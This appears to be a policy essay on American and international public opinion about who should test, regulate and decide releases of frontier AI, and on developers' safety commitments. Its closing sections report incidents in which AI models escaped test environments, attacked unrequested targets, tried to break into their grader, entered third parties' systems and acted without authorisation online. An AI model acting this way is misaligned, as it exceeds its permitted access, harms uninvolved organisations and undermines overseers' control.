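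Support is lower when the question includes a reason for the other side. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. The 59% is still a clear majority, but well below 86%. Wording can also raise support. When the AI Policy Institute (2026) asked likely voters in June 2026 about government testing of models before release, its question first mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks.

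The words "even if it slows down AI development" are meant to make respondents weigh a drawback, but most of them may not see slower development as one. In the AP-NORC survey, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, as did 63% in Pew's. When Quinnipiac asked what US companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Many of Quinnipiac's 86% were therefore accepting a slowdown they already wanted.

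### Who should test, write the rules and decide

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 adults that researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, conducted in March and April 2025. The first question asked how important it was that AI systems at or above human level "be monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity". On a ten-point scale, 78% answered 6 or higher and 48% answered 10. These high scores are not very surprising, because it would be odd to object to oversight by a "responsible" entity. Questions about who should do the overseeing produce much less agreement.

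In the second question, respondents chose whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" or "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues interpreted this as having no opinion, but it could equally mean that the respondent trusted nobody on the list. More than half of those who chose an arrangement picked one of the two partnerships.

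Managing and operating an AI system is a different job from overseeing it, though Sargent and colleagues present these answers as views on who should oversee advanced AI. A traveller may want a public agency to certify airliners without wanting it to run the airline. The survey's low enthusiasm for the US government is therefore weak evidence against a government tester, and other results in the paper suggest support for one. For each extra point of importance respondents gave to monitoring, their odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" rose by about 12%. Their odds of choosing a multinational partnership rose by about 23%, and their odds of choosing private firms fell by about 9%.

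Gallup asked about oversight more directly in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 72% of respondents said independent experts should conduct safety tests before release, 48% said the government should, and 37% said each company should. These figures add up to 157%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one tester. Since only 28% left out the experts, at least 20% of the sample must have chosen both experts and government. The survey therefore shows that people want independent experts involved, but not that they want the government to stay out.

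Gallup also asked who should create the rules. Among respondents, 54% said the government and 53% said companies working together on a shared set. Only 16% would let each company write its own rules, which is roughly how American safety frameworks work today.

Two Fox News polls, each of about 1,000 registered voters, show how the list of options can change the apparent winner. In December 2025, voters had to choose who should oversee AI. The tech industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments with 26%, Congress with 24% and the president with 11% (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The industry led only because the three public bodies split 61% between them. In May 2026, voters rated each body separately, and 54% said the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, compared with 51% for the federal government and 39% for the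 states (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). "Responsibility" is ambiguous here, since it can mean either a duty to behave well or a power to decide.

Verasight's June survey comes closest to asking who should have the final say on a release. Asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety, 49% of respondents chose the government, 16% chose the companies, and 35% were unsure. The share choosing the government was almost the same among Democrats (53%) and Republicans (52%).

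In the same survey, 80% supported giving the federal government authority to block the release of a system "found to pose a risk". Support was 31 points lower, at 49%, when the question described a disagreement, and a third of the public couldn't say who should win it. The wording "found to pose a risk" treats the risk as established, so respondents didn't have to decide whom to believe.

| What people had to judge | Government | Companies | Independent experts |
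|---|---|---|---|
| Who should test models before release (Vigers and Lall) | 48% | 37% | 72% |
| Who should create the rules (Vigers and Lall) | 54% | 53% jointly, 16% each for itself | – |
| Who should have a great deal of responsibility (Balara, May 2026) | 51% federal, 39% state | 54% | – |
| Whom they trust on AI governance (Fathom) | 51% federal agencies, 37% elected officials | 61% | 71% |
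| Who should have the final say in a dispute (Verasight) | 49% | 16% | – |

Companies get more support in this table when they share responsibility with others or when the question is about trust in general. But only 16% of respondents would let each company write its own rules, and the same share would let companies make the final decision.

### Why people want rules from a government they distrust

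Perhaps people want rules but would like somebody other than the government to make them. That would explain the high scores for independent experts, who have come first in all three waves of Fathom's surveys. But about half of Gallup's respondents also wanted government tests, and more than half wanted government rules. Experts also score higher because of the wording, since "independent" and "expert" are both words of praise, while "the government" reminds people of what they dislike about politics. Few respondents would know that an outside evaluator may depend on a developer for access to its models or for free computing time. Support might fall if a pollster named a particular organisation and described its funding.

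Another explanation is that people distrust the current officeholders more than the institutions. Pew's party reversal supports this, as does the gap in Fathom's survey between federal agencies (51%) and elected officials (37%). An earlier survey by GovAI (2019), a research centre then at Oxford, found that Americans trusted tech companies and non-governmental organisations more than the government to manage AI. But they most trusted universities and the US military, which is part of the government, to build it. A technical agency might therefore earn more trust than "the government" does in polls.

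Party loyalty cannot be the whole explanation, however. Even with their own party in the White House, 54% of Democrats in 2024 and 61% of Republicans in 2026 lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. A change of party in the White House would probably reverse again which party has more confidence, but leave most of the country unconvinced.

The best explanation is that most people accept the government's right to regulate AI but doubt its ability or will to do so. If they mainly feared an overbearing regulator, many would complain of too much regulation, but only 8% did so in either Annenberg survey. In March 2026, 74% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. People who think the government has done too little have reason both to lack confidence in it and to want more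 from it.

Democrats show the pattern most clearly. In February, 74% of them lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, and in June, 53% would have given it the final say over companies. If both figures describe the same population, at least 27% of Democrats held both views. This estimate is rough because the two pollsters used different samples and may have defined Democrats differently. A survey that asked the same people both questions would measure the overlap directly.

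People may also choose the government only because they distrust it less than companies. During a public dispute between the government and Anthropic, Verasight asked people which of the two they would trust more, if they had to pick, to judge whether a model was safe. The government got 30% and Anthropic 14%, while 56% were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. If those who picked the government only distrusted it less, their answers would support government authority over companies but would be weak evidence of how well they expect the government to use it.

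Nearly all of this evidence is American, and the puzzle may be specific to the United States. In a country that trusts its officials, people might both want rules and trust the government to make them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which collects international surveys, reports that the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Americans are more pessimistic. In Pew's survey, 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over 20 years and 40% expected a negative one. These questions concern the technology itself, but one survey experiment on who should govern AI covers seven countries.

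### How firm the opinions are

Many respondents are judging institutions that they know little about. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that 68% of adults described themselves as very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI in June 2026, up from 60% in 2025. But in Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), only 51% had heard of Anthropic's Claude when shown a list of AI tools. People can also use a chatbot at work without learning who approves its release. A third of Annenberg's respondents were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulation. A poll without a "not sure" option would count many of these people as supporters of one side or the other.

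Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 waves. Their answers in the two waves had a correlation of 0.64 on AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 on new data centres nearby, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. People were not answering at random, but a good number changed their minds within months. Across the two waves, the share of respondents who said there was "too little" regulation rose from 65% to 68%, which was within the margin of error. Opposition to data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, a real shift on a question where the drawbacks are local and easy to picture.

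A large majority can also hold its view without feeling strongly about it. Someone who supports independent standards in a poll may never base a vote on the issue or write to a representative, whereas a developer facing a costly delay will press its case. Legislators who ignore an 86% majority may have judged correctly that few of its members will punish them for it.

Fathom tested whether people would accept trade-offs. Support for verification stayed at 86% when the question added that it might slow innovation, and support for accountability stayed at 87% when the question mentioned liability risks for companies, though most respondents would not expect either drawback to affect them personally. Results were closer when respondents had to choose between two options. They preferred shared decision-making to leaving decisions to companies by 53% to 35%, and international coordination on artificial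 general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) to full US control by only 49% to 41%.

Respondents might give more weight to a downside that affected them directly. Medical research was the only one of 13 areas where more of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to do good than harm (57% to 16%). A pollster could ask whether they would wait three more months for a model that speeds up drug discovery if the delay cut the chance of a disaster from 3% to 1%. Without such answers, an agency could cite 86% support for safety standards and still not know how long the public would want it to hold back a model.

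## What survey experiments and public consultations show

A survey experiment can make people choose between aims that they could support at the same time in an ordinary poll. In December 2025, the political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg put such choices to 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

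The study is a conjoint experiment. Respondents saw two invented policies side by side and picked the one they preferred. A computer randomly set the purpose of each policy's rules (people's safety or technological innovation), who would develop them (government authorities or technology firms), and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. For example, a respondent might have to choose between company-written safety rules for one country and government-written innovation rules for many. Each respondent judged nine pairs: three on AI in the workplace, three on policing and three on warfare.

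The random draw isolates the effect of each feature. Government-written proposals were as likely as company-written ones to aim at safety and to apply internationally, so if respondents chose them more often, the reason must be who wrote them. Researchers measure the effect as the difference between how often people chose proposals with one version of a feature and how often they chose proposals with the other. If nobody cared about a feature, both versions would be chosen half the time and the difference would be zero.

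### A strong preference about goals, a weak one about authors

Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 56.3% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation 43.7% of the time, a difference of 12.5 percentage points. They chose government rules over company rules by 51.4% to 48.6%, a difference of 2.9 points, which is a little under a quarter of the effect of safety.

Those shares slightly understate both preferences. In about 43% of pairs the two proposals had the same author, so authorship could not affect the choice. When one proposal came from the government and the other from a company, respondents chose the government's about 52.5% of the time. When safety and innovation were compared directly, they chose safety about 61% of the time.

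Respondents chose the first-listed proposal 55.8% of the time, so many of them probably had no settled view about who should write the rules. Listing order affected choices four times as much as authorship did, but it does not bias the comparison because each author was equally likely to come first. Compared with the first block of questions, the government's lead was 4.0 points larger in the second block and 2.9 points larger in the third. The lead averaged 2.9 points over all three blocks, so it must have been only about half a point in the first. Some people may have started to care about authorship only after seeing it in several questions.

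There is little sign that the small average comes from two large camps, split by politics or by trust in technology companies, cancelling each other out. People on the left and right differed only modestly over government and company rules. Even respondents with high trust in technology companies slightly preferred government rules.

In the published estimates, company-written national rules aimed at safety would win about 53% of choices against a typical rival, while government-written national rules aimed at innovation would win about 44%. These figures don't show that the public would accept self-regulation as long as it puts safety first, because the experiment told respondents what the rules were for. Outside an experiment, people have to judge for themselves whether a company's rules serve safety, and far more of Verasight's respondents doubted this than believed it. They also favoured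 the government by a much wider margin when asked who should have the final say in a safety dispute, perhaps because a dispute already puts the company's judgement in doubt.

Respondents also rated each proposal from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. The least popular combination, national rules that companies write to promote innovation, scored about 4.5, and the most popular scored about 4.8. Lundgren and Tallberg compare the least popular combination to current US policy, which they call the least consistent with public preferences. The combination does rank last, but a score of 4.5 is still mild support.

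### Where the pattern breaks down

Respondents in only four of the seven countries clearly preferred government rules. The table shows the size of each preference in percentage points, with a minus sign where respondents leaned towards companies.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over companies |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 |
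| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* |

\* Too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Brazilians leaned slightly towards companies. The estimated lean was slightly larger in South Africa but much less certain, so Lundgren and Tallberg count South Africa, like India, as having no preference. They suggest that people are more open to private rule-makers where the state is poorly equipped to govern a complex technology. If they are right, a government that built up its technical staff might also win more acceptance as a rule-maker.

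Without China, the government's average lead falls from 2.9 points to about 1.6. Some Chinese respondents may also have hesitated to tell a survey company that they would rather leave the rules to private firms.

The government's lead also varied by subject. It was 4.6 points on policing and 3.4 on warfare, but only 0.6 on workplace AI, which is too small to count as a preference. Lundgren and Tallberg point out that firms are the main operators of AI at work. Police forces and armies belong to the state, so people may favour rules from whoever already runs the activity. It is hard to say who they would want to set the rules for a frontier model, which a private company builds but which could harm people with no connection to it.

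Elite respondents, those with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job, had an 8.5-point weaker preference for safety over innovation and an 8.6-point stronger preference for government rules than people with none of these characteristics. On this evidence, self-regulation is not especially popular among elites. However, 35% of Chinese respondents and 48% of Indian respondents were in the high-income group, compared with about 13% in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Chinese respondents as a whole had little preference for safety over innovation and strongly preferred government rules. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned the elite comparison in advance and mention no adjustment for country, so part of the gap between elites and others may reflect differences between countries.

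The experiment covered who should write rules, but not who should test a frontier model or decide on its release. Respondents could not choose independent experts, whom Americans rate highest as testers. The experiment also took place before the hacking incidents of 2026.

Lundgren and Tallberg separately asked whether AI requires regulation. The average answer was 5.3 out of 7, and trust in government made no clear difference. This fits the American polls in which people want rules from a government they distrust. But *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), which used data from a 2023 US survey, found that people who trusted the government more were also more likely to support slowing or banning advanced AI, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to support restrictions. The wording may explain the conflict, since agreeing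 that AI "requires regulation" takes little trust in government and supporting a ban takes more.

Both findings are correlations, so neither can show that more trust would change anyone's mind. In an experiment by Heinrich and Witko, which Bullock and colleagues summarise, presenting AI as a threat to jobs raised support for regulation among people who knew more about technology.

### Who should answer for AI, and to whom

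*When artificial intelligence meets accountability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a vignette experiment, in which participants read short invented scenarios that differ in a few chosen details. The scenarios concerned AI that supports decisions in the public sector. The account giver, who must answer for the decision, was the AI system itself, the officials who operated it or the developers who built it. The account holder, who can demand the answer, was a political leader, an expert or the citizens. This gave nine combinations, known as a 3 × 3 design.

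Participants considered humans more legitimate account givers than AI systems, and officials more legitimate than developers. They considered citizens more legitimate account holders than political leaders or experts.

The preference for citizens over experts does not necessarily conflict with polls in which independent experts come first, because those polls mostly ask about testing. Somebody can want experts to run the tests and still think that the experts, the agency and the company all owe citizens an explanation. Applied to a frontier model, that view would favour publishing the test results and the reasons for a release rather than sending them only to the company's board. The finding is weak evidence about private developers, though, because in the scenarios the state was using AI to make decisions about its own citizens, who have an obvious claim to an explanation. People may not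 think a private developer owes the same to strangers.

Surveys that ask directly about developers find that people assign them a great deal of responsibility. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports that 48.9% of participants named regulators and government bodies among those who should address the harms of generative AI, and 46.7% named AI companies. Participants often thought the companies were best placed to act because "They built it", and wanted regulators to make sure the companies acted. Few mentioned auditors or oversight boards.

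Specialists gave similar answers in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts. On nearly all of 24 risks, the median expert rated developers of general-purpose AI "highly" or "primarily" responsible, and governance bodies also scored high. But responsibility in this study included causing the harm, so a high rating does not mean the experts wanted developers to have the final say.

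### Whether an outside check makes a company more believable

Under the September accord, six companies are to hire external auditors, but it is unclear whether this will make the public more likely to believe their safety claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites research from several other industries in which audits made organisations' claims more credible than self-reporting alone. No published experiment appears to have tested whether audits have this effect for a frontier developer.

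The closest evidence comes from consumer uses of AI. *A consumer perspective of AI certification* (Blösser and Weihrauch, 2024) reports an online experiment on who should certify AI systems in four areas of decision-making. Participants approved most of government certification and preferred non-profit certifiers to for-profit ones. If the auditors under the accord are commercial firms, they will be the kind of certifier that participants liked least.

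Certification seems to affect trust. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) found in three experiments that a simple label raised people's trust in an AI system and their intention to use it. A label that also listed the principles behind the certificate had a stronger effect. Seeing a labelled system lowered people's trust in an unlabelled one. The evidence is limited, since the first experiment had only 128 participants, mostly living in Germany and recruited through social media and direct messages. The labels worked in high- and low-stakes situations alike, whereas an earlier study, *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski and colleagues, 2023), found a larger effect when the stakes were high.

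If frontier models followed the same pattern, the loss of trust in unlabelled systems would give developers a commercial reason to join a voluntary certification scheme. It would also hurt a small developer that had built a safe model but could not afford the audit. More seriously, the label raised trust without any change to the system behind it. A lenient auditor's seal might therefore reassure the public as much as a strict auditor's, even if the company had done nothing to deserve that trust.

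A researcher could test fairly cheaply whether the terms of an audit affect public support. Every respondent would read the same claim, for example that a new model cannot help anyone make a pathogen. The experiment would vary who had checked the claim, who had paid for the check, and whether the checker could have stopped the release. If support barely changed when the developer had paid, that would suggest that people respond to the word "audit" and give little weight to its terms.

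### Consultations run by developers

Developers have also asked the public for advice on how their models should behave. The best-known early attempt was Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 Americans, a sample that roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, contributed 1,127 statements proposing rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's suggestions. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, a list of principles that a model learns to apply to its own answers. About half of its content overlapped with the constitution Anthropic's staff had written, but it placed more weight on objectivity and accessibility.

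Anthropic then trained two research models, one on each constitution. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in tests and was about as capable as the other. Anthropic did not adopt the public constitution for its commercial model, Claude, but in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. Participants influenced the research model, but Anthropic decided which statements to drop, how to word the rest and what, if anything, to use in its product.

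In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop democratic ways of deciding how AI systems should behave. It had received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. The teams tried out tools such as online deliberation with AI assistance. The teams made no decisions about OpenAI's models, and the company had said in advance that the experiments were not meant to bind it. The main result was a new team inside OpenAI to collect public input.

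OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported later pilot studies with around 1,000 people. The Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) then reported a full attempt to turn public preferences into changes to that document. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

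The participants looked at 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their rankings. They did not read the Model Spec. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and the participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

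That 80% is weaker support for the Spec than it sounds, because it measures agreement with one model's reading of the document. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading. A model that had already learned what people like could agree with them even where the Spec was vague or didn't cover the issue. OpenAI also chose the prompts, which determined what disagreements could come up.

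Researchers and an AI system then used the rankings and explanations to draft changes to the Spec, and OpenAI reviewed the drafts internally. It adopted some, postponed others and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. Reviewers considered risks that participants had not had to weigh, such as whether looser rules would allow mass manipulation. This is a fair reason not to follow the rankings automatically. But OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their own views in them or changed their minds after hearing about the risks.

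OpenAI was fairly open about this. It published the data, which lets outsiders look for preferences that the company ignored, and it conceded that a largely automated process "may not offer enough legitimacy". It had started from the principle that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, yet its own staff made the final choice. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a continuing investment "to help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". So far, participants have been able to give their views, but they can't vote on the outcome or appeal when the company sets their preferences aside.

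The subject of the consultations also limits what they can contribute to decisions about safety. Anthropic and OpenAI asked people how a model should answer its users. Neither asked whether to release a particular model, or how dangerous a capability would have to be before the company held it back. Even on model behaviour, OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt public proposals for the higher levels of the Spec, especially the platform-level rules it sets for every user.

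## The record of developers' own safety decisions

Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety promises before 2026, so outsiders can compare those promises with what the companies did later. In 2026, Anthropic rewrote its best-known promise, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking one, and models from both companies entered third parties' computer systems. Anthropic also kept a powerful model off the market, though no law required it to.

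### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic adopted its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards a model would need at each one. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

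Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, and put a weaker promise in its place.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Anthropic will not train or deploy it | Anthropic will delay if it leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe |
| Safeguards for each level of capability | Requirements for Anthropic | Largely recommendations for the whole industry, plus a roadmap of Anthropic's own goals |
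| Reporting | Summaries of Anthropic's assessments | Regular risk reports, some with external review |

The old promise had an exception. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its own safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections, provided it acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to act. Version 3.0 made competitors' behaviour central to the policy, with an appendix of commitments that depend on what they do.

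Anthropic (2026) said the revision was meant to keep what had worked, correct what had not, and make its decisions more transparent. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, gave Time magazine a blunter reason, saying that Anthropic would help no one by stopping training models while its competitors raced ahead. In June, Anthropic argued in remarks reported by Dawn that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation it thought was missing.

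Anthropic's board could have stopped the change. It approves revisions after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the directors and has no financial stake in the company. Nobody outside Anthropic had a veto, because California law requires developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks but not to get permission for them. The version history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July.

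Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety". She also criticized the old policy, saying it had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm that chatbots already do through ordinary errors and misuse.

In Anthropic's defence, leaving a promise in place that it no longer intended to keep would have misled the public, and the risk reports give outsiders more to examine than they had before. But a promise to pause is valuable mainly when pausing would put the developer at a disadvantage. Anthropic dropped its promise because rivals had created that disadvantage, so the public lost the commitment in the situation it was meant for.

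### Choosing who gets Mythos

Six weeks later Anthropic made a much more cautious decision. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not offer it to the public. Selected organisations could use the model to find and repair software flaws under a programme named Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among them, and reported that roughly 40 more organisations responsible for critical software would get access.

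Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected the same ability to spread soon, possibly to people who would use it less carefully, and wanted to give defenders a head start.

The results so far support Anthropic's decision to limit access to the model instead of releasing it generally in April. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. Finding a flaw is only the first step towards repairing it, but a general release would have given criminals the tool on the same day as defenders.

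The way Anthropic chose the partners is harder to defend. Of the nine companies that Fortune named, four (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) had invested in Anthropic or pledged to. They also run much of the computing that everyone else depends on, which is a sound reason to start with them, but outsiders cannot tell how much either fact influenced the choice. Repairs to widely used software protect everyone who installs them, but a hospital or water company with its own specialised systems had to wait until Anthropic picked it. Hatheway's objection that the public had to rely on a few executives' discretion therefore holds even if the executives chose well.

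Critics of a developer's decision still have to say who should have made it instead. The US government is the obvious candidate, and it has had some power over access. Notices collected in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* record that a successor, Mythos 5, became unavailable to customers, and that Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations after the government approved this and lifted export controls. Export law lets officials decide who may receive a technology, mainly to keep it from foreign rivals, so they can interrupt access to a model without setting any standard for how safe it must be.

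### The accusation against OpenAI

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. On February 10, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had put the model in the high-risk category but did not appear to have added those safeguards before releasing it.

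OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". On OpenAI's reading, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company judged that this model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI explained its reading in the safety report published with the model, so the public learned of it only when the product that depended on it was released.

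OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* gives the accusation some support, since it says the model can take on "long-running tasks" involving research and complex execution. But the same passage describes a user steering the model as it works, so the phrase does not prove that OpenAI was wrong about the model's autonomy.

No ruling on the accusation appears to be public. California's attorney general can sue a developer under the law, but a group like the Midas Project can only complain.

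In its favour, OpenAI said that it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity even though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. A less careful company could have waited for proof, released the same model without the label, and avoided the accusation. If California punished OpenAI on these facts, other developers might delay applying such labels.

Developers might also learn to write vague safety frameworks, since an ambiguous promise is hard to break. Contract law has a partial remedy. When the parties disagree about an unclear term, courts often interpret it against whoever wrote it. If a state read safety frameworks the same way, developers would have a reason to be precise, though some would respond by promising less.

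### Tests that reached real companies

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The episode became known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, named in part after Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a group of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he told other developers to act as if the incident had happened to them and acknowledged that less severe ones had happened at his own company.

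Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs, according to TechSpot, and traced the three incidents to six of them, about one in 23,500. Its September assessment covered four incidents, so the first count was not final.

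Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The company called this a "failure of operational security". It also admitted that its models were not "perfectly aligned", because they had carried on despite signs that the systems around them were real. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards in customers' versions.

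A separate incident makes it hard to blame only a faulty connection. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

The organisations whose systems the models entered are the kind of bystanders that the argument from consent concerns. They had not agreed to take part in the tests and could not check how well the companies had isolated their models. The first people who could have prevented the intrusions were the companies' own staff and the contractors who built the test environments. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers had seen a warning sign in May but missed its importance.

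Both companies then disclosed a good deal publicly, and Anthropic encouraged other laboratories to search their own records. METR published an investigation of the OpenAI incident in August, and Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate its incidents too. The terms are generous in that METR gets transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. But the agreement runs for eight weeks and continues only if both sides agree, so Anthropic can decline to extend an investigation that is going badly for it. Some critics also question METR's personal ties to the laboratories.

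Much of this openness was voluntary. California's reporting duty deals mainly with incidents that kill or injure somebody, so it may not have applied here. A company that never searched its old test runs would have had nothing to disclose, and its record would have looked better than Anthropic's. As long as disclosure depends on companies choosing to look, the public cannot treat a lack of disclosures as evidence of safety.

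The lead lawmakers behind three state laws quickly called the behaviour "a warning shot to us all" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They argued that much of the country's digital infrastructure was at risk if researchers could not reliably prevent models from going rogue.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic was the second leading AI laboratory to reveal a temporary pause in some of its advanced training, after OpenAI. Each company could stop part of its work without waiting for its rivals.

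### Four leaders ask for a slower pace

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other companies, including some senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a lasting slowdown in AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described an emerging consensus that progress might soon have to slow, but that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone.

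The heads of the companies said something similar in September. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei published his essay on the morning of September 12, and that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed it by evening. They posted their endorsements separately and signed no joint pledge. Hassabis added that the details needed working through. The four therefore agreed on going slower, but not on how much slower or on who would decide.

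Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. AI had been doing more of this work since roughly the summer, which could let progress outrun developers' ability to control the results. The second was the OpenAI incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

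His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

A company can take the plan's first step without its rivals, but that step only lets outsiders verify how fast the company is going. The parts of the plan that would slow it down all need the agreement of rivals or governments. Amodei also stressed that pacing does not mean halting.

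How much outside enforcement a slowdown would need depends on what the companies want. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does best by racing while its rivals wait, so an agreement fails unless somebody enforces it. But if each company would rather slow down with the others than race ahead alone, they are in an assurance game, and each only needs confidence that the others are keeping their word. Trustworthy evaluators might be enough to provide that confidence.

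The leaders' statements suggest an assurance game, but the money at stake makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, preparing to sell shares, and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and he sees this as a reason to stop entrusting people like Amodei with so much power.

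David Sacks attacked the plan by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". His challenge is partly fair. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down by as much as their lead over China without falling behind, and the same reasoning applies to a company that leads its rivals. If Anthropic were six months ahead, it could spend several of those months on safety and stay ahead.

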